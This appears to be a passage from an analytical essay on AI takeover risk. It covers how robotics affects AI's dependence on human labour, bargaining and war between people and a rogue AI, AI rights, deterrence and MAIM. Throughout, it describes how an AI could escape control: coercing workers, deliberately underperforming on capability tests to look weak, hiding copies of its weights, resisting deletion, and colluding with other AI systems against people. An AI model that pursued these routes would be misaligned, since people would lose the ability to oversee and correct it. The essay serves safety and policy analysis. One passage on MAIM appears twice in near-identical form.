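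Starship's slow growth may be due more to concerns about profit than to the limits of its technology. An AI trying to stay alive could accept costs that would bankrupt a delivery company. If each robot broke down after every 168 hours of work and took another robot eight hours to fix, repairs would take up about 5 per cent of the robots' working time, not counting the work of making parts. That would be manageable if robots could do the repairs, but so far people do them.

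Lee's point about unwritten knowledge is harder to answer. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular technicians know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, since chip production already falls short of demand. Cotra also argues that a very capable AI could recover much of the knowledge by trial and error, but nobody has tested this in a chip factory.

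Both forecasts predate METR's autumn finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If Cotra is right about the control software, that finding should bring her date closer. It should affect Lee's date much less, because his forecast depends on factories, repairs and experience.

### Robots at work in 2026

Humanoid robots are starting to do useful work, mostly one narrow task at a time. At BMW's factory in South Carolina, a robot built by Figure moves parts from containers into trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW manager admitting that such robots are "still slower than humans". Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doubts that factories need humanoids, because simpler machines can do many of the same jobs more cheaply.

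The best Chinese results are impressive but limited. According to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error. On another line it tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. The sewing-technology company Aitu says its robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97 per cent of the time, but only for one product and one type of cloth. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots cannot yet run a whole production process without people. He expects robots to start working together across several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030.

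Even a 97 per cent success rate is low for a long job. If a repair had 20 steps of that difficulty and the robot could not retry any of them, it would finish 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent, of its repairs. Retrying helps when the robot detects its mistake and hasn't broken anything, which is more often the case when handling cloth than when working on a live power line.

Homes are a better test of how robots cope with the unfamiliar. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's claim that its robots completed 56 per cent of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 per cent. The large improvement from training data supports Cotra's view that software is the main obstacle. However, the robots still failed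 44 per cent of these household trials, so they are not ready to maintain a power station.

Robot hands are improving too. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms of its latest robot. NEO, a home robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, has hands that sense touch and control their force, though Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still lacks reliable autonomy for everyday chores. The Russian magazine Computerra reported in October 2026 that NEO was on sale for 20,000 dollars but that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Buyers are therefore paying partly for a remote operator's labour.

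### How the safeguard could end

Machines' need for human labour protects people only until robots can do the work, and that change might come suddenly, since one software update can improve every robot of a model. In a paper on robots, RAND warns that millions of them may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Lee expected a gradual process lasting decades, which would leave time to change course. A gradual process is much less certain if companies sell millions of physically capable robots before the software to match exists.

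Governments could try to prolong machines' dependence on human labour. One of Lee's readers proposed banning robots as dexterous as people, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another preferred to allow repair robots only when supervised by an operator on site. The first replied that inspectors could recognise a dexterous hand more easily than a hidden wireless connection. Either rule would be expensive, and a country that ignored it would gain an economic advantage over those that obeyed.

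The safeguard could also fail while machines still needed people, because people might go on working for an AI that had taken control. It could pay, deceive or threaten them, as human rulers have done. After the Dutch surrender, railway workers ran trains for the German occupiers for four years, including those that carried more than 100,000 Jews towards the death camps. About 30,000 of the workers went on strike in September 1944 at the request of the government in exile. The Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains and blocked food shipments, which contributed to a famine that killed some 20,000 people.

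An AI without capable robots could not use them to replace striking workers. But a strike against it could hurt people just as badly, since the workers who supply data centres with electricity also supply hospitals and water pumps. Technicians inside the data centres could strike with less harm to everyone else, but there are few enough of them that an AI might find other people to replace them.

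AI might not need many willing workers. If sustaining it takes 40 million people, that is only about 1 per cent of the world's workforce of some 3.6 billion, so there might still be enough workers even if 95 per cent refused. The willing ones would need the right skills and would have to be in the right places, such as a particular mine in Chile. AI could reduce the need for skills by giving unskilled workers cameras and earpieces and telling them exactly what to do. Lee thinks a society could run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, though he hopes people would refuse.

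### Signs that machines need fewer people

Cotra wants researchers to map every stage of AI production, count the people it requires, and track how that number changes. A fall from tens of millions to one million would still leave AI dependent on a large and scattered workforce. If the number fell to a few thousand, she warns, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain a takeover.

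Until someone makes that count, progress in robot hands and the price and durability of humanoids can partly substitute for it. Lee would also watch whether factories buy humanoids or specialised machines. Specialised machines tend to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to a person, so their spread would suggest that people were still essential. Total sales of humanoids are less informative because they include robots that do not help keep data centres running. HumanoidMegaHub, a site that tracks the industry, attributes most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 to theme parks, shops and other public places.

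Robots that repaired other robots without help would be stronger evidence that machines can do without human labour, as would a power station or chip factory that ran for months with nobody inside. Engineers could also check whether utility workers can still run the grid by hand, as Ukrainian workers did in 2015. If they have lost that skill, people have become more dependent on machines, even if machines still need human labour.

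## Deterrence, bargaining and the balance of power between people and AI

The ability to win a fight does not always prevent one. A side that is ahead now but expects to fall behind has a reason to attack while it can, and its opponent has a reason to hide its growing strength or strike first. People may be the side that expects to fall behind AI, since faster research and growing robot production could reduce their physical lead. Whether the two sides would fight depends on what each could gain from a deal and whether either could trust the other to keep it.

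### Why enemies fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational enemies should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to. In his example, two parties dispute 100 dollars, and fighting costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both would do better with any split that gave each more than 30.

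The same reasoning applies to a prize worth 1 that humans and an AI both want. Let *p* be the humans' chance of winning a war, *h* what the war would cost humans and *a* what it would cost the AI. Both sides then prefer peace whenever the humans' share *x* satisfies

p − h < x < p + a

As long as war causes some loss, there is always a way to share the disputed prize that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided. He thinks division is possible in most disputes, because the parties can add money or other concessions, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out building contracts.

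The formula also shows what a peaceful settlement would be worth to people. Suppose that an AI would win 99 times in 100 and that its losses from war would equal only 0.001 of the prize's value. It would concede at most 0.011, or about 1 per cent of the prize. Both sides would still prefer that settlement to war, but humans would have lost nearly everything without any fighting. Military strength can secure a share of the prize, and a side whose strength declines should expect a smaller share next time.

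Fearon finds two main reasons why rational enemies fail to reach a deal. One is private information. If both parties to the 100-dollar dispute are sure they would win, each expects 80 dollars from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving that strength may give away its advantage. In 1903 Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria, believing that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese knew more about the strength of both armies, but the Russians would not have believed a bare claim, and a full explanation would have revealed the Japanese plan. Japan attacked in 1904 and won the war.

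An AI could have the same difficulty. To prove that it could shut down a power grid, it might reveal the software flaw it would use, but engineers would then repair the flaw.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to honor the deal once it grows stronger. Countries face this problem because no court or police force can make them keep their promises, and a rogue AI and humans would face it too.

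### An opponent that nobody can measure

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's model to AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would be no threat, and much stronger ones would have little need to bargain. He doesn't assume that the systems have a government, because they might fight as rebels do in a civil war.

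Goldstein first argues that people and AI would probably disagree about who would win a war between them. Developers measure AI mostly with tests, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. Neither side has a past war of this kind to learn from. The weapons might be mostly digital, and biological and chemical weapons would not harm software. Researchers cannot yet reliably read an AI system's plans from its internal workings, and a system may behave differently outside the conditions in which they tested it.

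Goldstein recognises that two equally uncertain sides need not disagree, and shared uncertainty might make both more cautious. He therefore adds reasons why their estimates would differ. An AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and either side may bluff. People may also be overconfident. Goldstein points out that if they think of AI as a tool that can never resist them, they will in effect treat their own victory as certain and see no reason to bargain. Anyone who fully believes the argument from force is in this position. If the belief is wrong, people could refuse a deal they would have accepted had they known the odds.

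Bluffing might also work differently than it does between countries. Weak countries often pretend to be strong, but an AI that is growing stronger has a reason to look weak, so that people feel no need to act. Better tests of an AI's abilities would reduce this danger only if the AI could not deliberately do badly on them.

### A temporary lead: a worked example

Goldstein's second argument concerns shifts in power, and a calculation based on Fearon's model shows why they are dangerous. Suppose that humans and an AI dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. Whoever wins a war gets the prize from then on, and war reduces humans' payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens. Humans would have a 0.9 probability of winning today, but only 0.3 tomorrow, when the AI is stronger.

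If humans fight today, they can expect

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7

If they wait, the most the AI can offer them today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow it has no reason to offer more than humans could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.2 = 1.2

Humans attack, even though the AI would willingly give up everything it has today. If *q* is their chance of winning tomorrow, they keep the peace only when

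1 + q − 0.1 ≥ 1.7

which means that *q* must be at least 0.8. Their chance can fall by no more than a tenth before war becomes the better choice.

A binding deal would leave both sides better off than war. Humans might get everything today and 0.75 tomorrow, a total of 1.75, which beats the 1.7 they expect from war. The AI would keep 0.25 tomorrow, whereas war today would bring it 0.2 on average, before subtracting its own losses. But humans know today that the AI could refuse tomorrow to hand over more than 0.2. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack.

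Making war more damaging does surprisingly little to preserve peace. If humans' losses from war rose from 0.1 to 0.2, fighting today would be worth 0.1 less to them, but so would waiting, because the AI could offer them less tomorrow. With these chances of winning, their losses would have to reach 0.8, or 40 per cent of everything at stake, before peace was as good for them as fighting.

Real governments are more hesitant to attack than the players in this model. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It expected to lose that monopoly, and some Americans called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman rejected the idea. Fearon thinks German fear of Russia's growing army made Germany readier to risk war in 1914, though it probably did not cause the war by itself. People also don't act as a single player, and the companies and governments that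 profit from an AI might defend it. The example is still a serious problem for the argument from force, because people in it have the greatest incentive to attack when they can destroy any machine (premise 1) but will later lose that ability (contrary to premise 2).

### Sudden gains and bargains about power

Goldstein expects AI's power to grow through self-improvement and as developers train models with more data and computing power. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models grow. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational enemies can often keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually, but not if it jumps suddenly.

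Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that many apparent sudden jumps in AI ability disappear when researchers give a model partial credit for nearly correct answers. But a country's military position can still change abruptly if an AI passes a practical threshold, such as finding its first way into a well-defended network.

Some bargains would shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for a few small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining with AI. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and so do people who let an AI improve itself. Allowing only a little self-improvement may not help much, because it would still cause some of the shift that people fear.

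### Keeping a war limited

If fighting did start, both sides might want to limit it. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that enemies can agree on a limit without speaking if it is obvious to both, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. Schelling called these limits focal points. For example, most people choose 1 when asked to pick the same positive whole number as a stranger.

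Focal points in war, such as sparing cities, usually depend on the two sides being similar, since each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities, civilians or prisoners that people could spare in return, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein fears that a war between people and AI could therefore become total even if neither side wanted that.

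His proposals follow from his three arguments:

- **Information.** Developers should measure military abilities better, study how AI systems reach decisions, run war games, and build systems that weigh evidence in ways people recognise.
- **Shifts in power.** Governments should limit how fast AI improves, and in particular how far AI can improve itself.
- **Focal points.** Military AI should be clearly distinct from civilian AI. People might also match each human city with a group of computers, so that both sides know what an attack would cost, or give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

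He also suggests building AI systems in many different ways to make it harder for them to unite, strengthening their ties to existing countries, and bringing them into democratic institutions.

Slowing improvement is the most convincing of these proposals. In the worked example, it would prevent war by keeping humans' chance of winning tomorrow above 0.8, without requiring anyone to trust the AI. An AI territory seems much less wise. It might make a war easier to limit, but it would also give AI systems the secure base that Karnofsky thinks they would need to win one, and make it harder to keep them from uniting, which Goldstein himself wants to do.

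### Trade, compromise and rights for AI

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the MIRI study) is more optimistic. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), written before he co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, he argued that the first AI agents with goals of their own will be too weak to take over the world. People could modify or shut them down at any time, so the agents would look for some kind of freedom, and might try to escape if they could not get it legally. He suggests giving them a legal way to pursue their goals.

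A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes the economic case for compromise. Economists often assume that people care only about their own interests, yet expect most people to trade rather than fight because trade is cheaper and safer than war. An AI could therefore prefer trade without having human values, but it would need enough information and some way to negotiate. Goldstein doubts that these conditions, among others, would be met.

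The most detailed proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). It starts from current law, under which an AI system is property that its owner may delete at will. A company has a strong incentive to replace a system whose goals differ from its own, which gives the system a strong incentive to resist. The paper represents this conflict with invented payoffs, listing the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

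| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be fragile. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would do so only if they got more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone, and the AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it gets from fighting. If the AI's forced work produces 5,000, humans can satisfy both conditions by giving it 1,500 and keeping 3,500, but if it produces 3,999, no division satisfies both. The AI would also doubt that people would respect a right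 that cost them money.

Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. No court could enforce a promise not to start a war, because the winner could abolish the court. But each small trade makes both sides a little richer. If a trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

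Their model leaves out the chance that trade will end for some other reason, and they say that valuing future gains less would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But it could mean that no number of trades would be enough. If the relationship has a chance *d* of ending after every trade, the whole series is worth 3/d on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.0006. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, trade is worth 3,000, and attacking is the better choice however many trades might have followed. This may not matter if the two sides make millions of trades a day, but it would matter a great deal if either expected a crisis soon.

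Salib and Goldstein concede that the peace would also be fragile because, even when trade is worth more than war, attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack. Giving AI systems rights might help by showing early that people mean to cooperate, and Salib and Goldstein would rather grant those rights too soon than too late. They think people could still unite against AI systems that turned dangerous. But some users fought to get GPT-4o back, which suggests that some people might side with the AI systems.

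### What people could still sell

Trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, humans could have something to sell even if AI did every job better. Suppose an AI could use its robot to repair a server in an hour or to earn $1,000 in that hour doing other work. A human technician who takes five hours and charges $50 an hour would do the repair for $250, so the AI would be $750 better off hiring her.

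The comparative advantage argument is correct as long as robot time is scarce. But if the AI can get another robot for $10 an hour, the technician has to do the whole repair for less than $10. That is less than $2 for each hour she works, and she may not be able to live on it. Comparative advantage makes some trade worthwhile, but it doesn't set a minimum wage.

*AGI and War* replies to the economist Garett Jones, who pointed out that powerful people today usually trade with weak ones instead of robbing them. It argues that human labour now produces most of what the world values, so killing people would destroy most of what a conqueror might want. This would no longer be true if machines did nearly all the work.

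Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Both cases involve people who needed one another for many things and expected to go on living side by side. Trade does not always prevent war, however, as Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

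If both sides can foresee a date when AI will no longer gain from trade, the peace may fail well before then. On the last day, neither side has anything to lose by attacking, so each has a reason to attack the day before, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein note that their result holds only if the relationship has no known end. To avoid such a date, they would bar AI systems that have rights from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. Courts could at least take property from AI systems that owned it, but the courts would have to stay stronger than the AI systems they judged.

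### Can people deter an AI?

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh its benefit. For this to work on an AI, the AI would have to value something people could destroy and believe the threat. It would also have to expect better treatment if it behaved, and Salib and Goldstein think current law doesn't give it reason to. An AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway loses nothing more by rebelling.

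The off switch looks more useful as a deterrent than as a guarantee. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, peace at 0.5 and a failed takeover at 0. If people could stop six in ten attempts, an attempt would be worth only 0.4 on average, and the AI would do better to keep the peace. This is the best argument for keeping the ability to use force even when it might fail. But if peace were also worth 0 to the AI, even a 1 per cent chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile. The threat works much better alongside some reward for good behaviour, such as a legal right or more computing time.

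Deterrence is harder in some cases. An AI that did not mind being destroyed, as long as it finished some task, could be deterred only by a threat to the task, and people might not know what the task was. Copies of an AI could treat the destruction of one copy as a minor loss. Large threats, such as blacking out a continent, may be hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt people badly. An AI could exploit this by taking many small steps, none of which seemed serious enough to justify that harm.

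Salib and Goldstein suggest a threat that would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people, such as a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. The system would have to be safe from false alarms and out of the AI's reach, and chips already in use would keep working.

Surprise makes deterrence less stable. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. No settlement is safe if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined losses from war. Suppose humans win with probability 0.7 if they strike first and 0.3 if the AI does. The difference is 0.4, so if each side's losses from war are 0.1, one of them will prefer to attack under any settlement. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common between countries.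 A conflict with an AI confined to one data centre might come close, because shutting it down in time could end the conflict at once.

During the Cold War, the nuclear powers hid some of their missiles in submarines so that neither side could win with a surprise attack. An AI could get the same protection by hiding copies of its weights. Peace might then be more stable, but people would no longer be able to destroy the AI, and the argument from force depends on that ability.

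Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that there may be no stable balance between people and far more capable AI. Agreements among humans last partly because no person is stronger than everyone else combined, so someone can usually punish a cheater. Fearon's formula leads to a similar conclusion, since an AI that was almost certain to win with few losses would concede almost nothing. Deterrence and trade are therefore most promising while AI is dangerous but not overwhelmingly strong, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

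### Would AI systems keep one another in check?

If people could not balance a powerful AI themselves, other AI systems might. Karnofsky lists "AI checks and balances" among his reasons for hope. Developers could have AI systems look for mistakes and dangerous behaviour in one another's work, and reward the systems that find them. He recognises the danger that the systems might cooperate with each other instead.

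Copies of the same AI model would be the most likely to cooperate with each other. Systems from different companies might have less in common, but they could still share an interest in removing human restrictions, even if they disagreed about everything else.

*Freeing Thucydides*, named after the historian who blamed a Greek war on Sparta's fear of rising Athens, suggests that AI could help prevent such wars. If two countries both trusted their AI systems, the systems might negotiate a deal that bound both countries, solving the commitment problem that leads to preventive wars. Even systems with opposite goals should prefer a fair lottery to a destructive fight, unless one of them values the other's losses for their own sake. However, AI systems that could make such binding deals could also make them with one another against people, who might be the only party whose promises nobody could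 verify.

A balance among strong powers doesn't necessarily protect a weak one. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each tried to stop the others from gaining too much. They kept their balance by dividing Poland among themselves in three stages, and by 1795 it no longer existed as a state. Rival AI systems might compete for decades and still agree to divide what belonged to humans. People would be safer if some of the systems reliably served them, but that safety would come from those systems' goals rather than from the balance of power.

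### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments may use force against each other's AI long before any AI is worth bargaining with. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

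"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that the first country with superhuman AI could dominate all the others, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore want to stop it in time. They could begin by spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every major power expected this, none would gain by racing ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed itself. It argues that countries are already close to MAIM, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make MAIM more stable, it recommends that governments agree on what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities.

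In the worked example's terms, a rival that sabotages an AI project is trying to keep its own chances from falling later without starting a full war. Under MAIM, rivals would also use force when it works best, while the AI is still in a few known buildings.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a decisive advance in AI may be a better algorithm running on computers that look unchanged. Rivals could easily strike too late or strike a harmless project by mistake. They also could not be sure that destroying one site would cause much delay.

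Escalation is at least as serious a problem. A government that believed its AI project would soon make it safe might treat an attack on the project as an act of war. If it expected an attack, it might also hide its best work or rush to finish it, and rushing could make an accident with the AI more likely. Defenders of MAIM can answer that nuclear deterrence also had unclear limits and frightening false alarms, and that an unrestrained race would be worse. That is a reasonable argument for discussing limits in advance, but a weaker reason to expect them to hold in a crisis.

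MAIM would do little about an AI that had already escaped, because there would be no government to threaten. It might protect the AI for a while if each power blamed the other, as participants in RAND's exercises tended to do.

### What the United States and China said in 2026

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi have since discussed AI more broadly. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American side had announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. All four groups in RAND's exercises had wanted such a channel before any crisis.

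The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

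These statements could make accidental war less likely, especially if officials test the incident channel before they need it. But the statements do not solve the commitment problem between the two countries, because either could gain an advantage by letting its weapons act faster than a human can. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer chose a target or spent two seconds approving a program's choice.
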